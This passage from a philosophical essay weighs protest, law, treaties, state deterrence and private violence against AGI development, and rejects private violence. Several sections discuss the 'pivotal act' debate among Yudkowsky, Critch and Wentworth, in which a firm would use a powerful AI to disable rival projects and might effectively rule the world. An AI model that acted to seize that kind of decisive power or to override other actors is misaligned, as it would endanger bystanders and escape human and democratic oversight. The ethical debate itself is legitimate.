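People who commit civil disobedience break the law openly and without violence, and usually accept the punishment. In February 2025, police in San Francisco arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's office. That November, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during one of Altman's public appearances to serve him with a subpoena in a case against the protesters.

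Blocking a door for a few hours easily passes the proportionality test if the people inside are helping to endanger everyone. It inconveniences others, such as delivery drivers, only slightly. The chance of success is harder to judge. A sit-in won't stop a training run, so it has to work by persuading the public, who may be more annoyed than persuaded. But protesters act in the open, so anyone can respond to them, and a court can decide what they owe.

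American courts rarely accept necessity as a defence for breaking the law in protest. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office in Tucson to oppose American policy in El Salvador. The federal appeals court that heard their case requires defendants claiming necessity to show that they chose the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that their act would directly help to prevent it, and that they had no legal alternative. It ruled that people who break a law that isn't itself the target of their protest can never meet these conditions, partly because they can always petition Congress.

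State courts are sometimes more generous. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Washington let George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked a railway line to protest coal and oil trains, argue necessity to a jury because he had evidence that years of lawful efforts had failed. A jury might reasonably acquit Taylor and still convict someone who blocked OpenAI's doors, since lawful efforts to restrain AI are much more recent. Losing in court wouldn't show that the protesters acted wrongly, because a judge may be right not to let each citizen decide when the law has failed, even if the protest was justified.

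### Laws, and who deserves compensation

The builders' liability matters most in judging a law against building AGI, because they would bear most of its cost. A government that takes a farmer's field for a motorway has to pay him because he has done nothing to lose his claim to it, but an attacker has no claim to compensation for being stopped. If building AGI wrongs everyone, shareholders who lose billions because of a halt have little claim to compensation, at least if they knew what they were investing in.

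The patients who would have to wait longer for cures are in the workman's position, not Attacker's. A legislature can justify the delay only because the halt saves far more people, and people harmed for that reason have a claim to compensation. Legislators could meet part of that claim by funding specialised medical research during the halt. It would be odd for a government to compensate investors in AGI and give the patients nothing, but this might happen because the investors have better lobbyists.

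Governments have also shown that they can interrupt an AI company's plans without violence. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials objected to its capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Those measures concerned releases, and training would be harder to control, but they make it less plausible that force and inaction are the only options.

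An enforced treaty raises a more serious problem, because countries might have to use force against any country that broke it. Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine in 2023 for a worldwide ban on large training runs, backed by military action if necessary, and accepted some risk of nuclear war. Suppose enforcing the treaty in case B carried a 5% chance of a war that killed a billion people, or 50 million expected deaths. The treaty saves about 418 million lives after subtracting the patients who die waiting, which is more than eight for each expected death from war. If the chance of war were 20%, it would save only about two for each expected death, and many people who accept the wide test would no longer support using force. They might still support a treaty enforced through inspections and trade sanctions.

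### States that threaten each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes deterrence instead. A country wouldn't try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it roughly describes the great powers' current position.

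The proposal has advantages over a pivotal act. States would announce their threats in advance, so a country could avoid sabotage by holding back, and if deterrence worked, nobody would have to sabotage anything. Sabotage that only damaged equipment would also put fewer bystanders at risk than a war.

But nuclear deterrence works partly because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. An ordinary training run is much harder to tell from a bid for dominance, and a government that guessed wrong would be like the homeowner with the shotgun. The country it attacked might retaliate, and the war could kill people in countries that had no part in the race. AI deterrence also aims to stop one country from winning alone, so two countries that developed equally dangerous AI at the same speed might never trigger it.

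The governments' own conduct also weakens their case. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese project while letting American companies race, it couldn't call the Chinese project uniquely wrongful. Its claim to be defending humanity would be stronger if it had first offered to stop its own companies.

### Private violence

Even if governments can threaten force, an individual who believes the warnings can't use it, because private violence fails every condition on defence except, at most, liability. It isn't necessary while people can campaign, vote, strike and sue, and while lawsuits seeking a halt are before the courts. It has almost no chance of working, because thousands of people in several countries can continue the research. It would probably make things worse by driving research into secrecy and giving politicians a reason to treat everyone who worries about AI as a criminal. The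 attacker would be relying on his own estimate of a risk that experts disagree about enormously. He would also very likely injure people who aren't liable to violence, or to any harm at all.

The claim that everyone is going to die anyway wouldn't justify violence either. Some philosophers defend hopeless resistance, such as that of a man who shoots at the gang surrounding him although he knows they will kill him, because they think he is standing up for his own dignity. That is at best a reason to resist people who are trying to murder you, and it doesn't justify harming an engineer to make a point about extinction. Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is about as great as it could be, has also rejected violence by individuals.

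### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act, and for a treaty

Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that someone would have to carry out a pivotal act are better than critics of the idea sometimes allow. He and Critch both accept that making the first AGI safe saves nobody if less careful groups can still build their own. Yudkowsky doubts that mild uses of AI, such as improving public debate, would stop those groups. He also thinks that anything powerful enough to stop them can't be safe merely because it is weak, writing that "there are no pivotal weak acts" (quoted in Critch 2022, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*).

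Yudkowsky's later support for a treaty follows from much the same premises. If a pivotal act requires a powerful AI that does what its makers want, and nobody is on course to build one in time, nobody can carry out the act safely. Governments would enforce a treaty with inspectors and armies, which they already have. His argument is therefore a good reason to reject case C, where the firm has to trust an AI strong enough to disable the firm's rivals.

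Critch objects in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that means to shut its rivals down by force has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. They will find it hard to work with outsiders, and as the company grows they will start to distrust one another. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Staff also change jobs and talk, so the rivals will learn of the plan. The rivals will then race harder and take more risks, because coming second could mean being shut down by force as well as losing customers.

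The figures for case C support him. Suppose the planning company has a one-in-ten chance of ever being able to attack. The attack would lower total risk by 0.2 percentage points, so the plan lowers it by only 0.02 points on average. If the plan frightened rivals into raising the risk of extinction by even 0.025 points (one chance in 4,000), people would be safer without it.

Critch wants humanity to have some means of shutting down an AI that has escaped control, but he doesn't want the AI companies to be the ones preparing it. In the second post he suggests a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change in their own territory. It could happen gradually, and no single group would have to alarm everybody else.

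John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that governments haven't banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, even though everyone understands plagues and hardly anyone makes money from the work. He asked why governments should do better with AI. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", enough to outweigh all the damage Critch described. He complained that Critch hadn't compared that gain with the damage. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act as if nothing had led up to it.

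Wentworth is right that listing a plan's problems doesn't show that the alternative is better. But he estimates the chance of carrying out the act, and the table shows that a successful attack can be a bad bet. Events since 2022 also fit Critch's view somewhat better. He predicted that companies could win outsiders over by demonstrating alarming capabilities. Axios reports that when Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how well its Mythos model found security flaws, the Trump administration took on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. That is still very far from the worldwide ban Wentworth had in mind.

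Another commenter asked what the company was supposed to do the day after. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and other companies would make new chips. To prevent that, the company would need an AI that could defeat every army on Earth, and would more or less have to become the world's government. Building an AI that could do this safely might be no easier than solving the whole problem of alignment. Wentworth accepted that destroying chips wouldn't be enough, but thought there might be ways to prevent new ones without provoking governments.

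Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Critch's alternative. He asked what violence a worldwide shutdown system would involve if some countries refused to join, and said he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". This is a fair challenge to anyone who describes a treaty without saying how to enforce it. It is a weaker argument for letting one company act, because a company carrying out a pivotal act would have to deal with the same countries, with fewer people checking what it does.

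On a milder view, nobody should set out to perform a pivotal act, but a careful team that unexpectedly found itself able to perform one should do so. This avoids most of the harm from planning but not the harm to bystanders. And if everyone knew that careful teams thought this way, their rivals would still have much the same reason to fear them.

### Lawful action only, and doubts about the risk

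Torres and Carlsmith both condemn the race, and both propose to restrain it through public institutions. On a view like theirs, the parity argument defeats the objection that a law or treaty would impose a decision on everyone, but it doesn't permit private force. The ethics of defence supports this. The builders lose some of their protection, but nobody else does, so the argument helps most with measures that mainly burden them.

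Supporters of a pivotal act may reply that lawful action could come too late. They may be right, in which case the necessity condition would no longer count against the firm in case C. But the firm would still need a real chance of success, good evidence that its own AI was safe, and a benefit large enough to justify endangering billions of people.

People like Newport deny that the risk is large enough to change anything. If they are right, the attack is much worse than it looks in case C, since it would raise the total risk from 1% to 3.7%. The builders would also keep nearly all their ordinary protection, and regulators could treat them like any other software company.

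But the builders can't rely on this as much as the sceptics can. The encyclopedia describes a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and shouts, "Time to die!" Many philosophers think that if the stranger hits him, the prankster has no complaint, even though he was never dangerous. The builders deserve more sympathy than the prankster, because they aren't joking and don't want to frighten anybody into submission. Still, if a company's leaders told the world that their product might kill everyone, and a government stopped them because it believed them, they would have little right to complain if the danger turned out to be imaginary, though patients who died waiting for a cure would have every right to.
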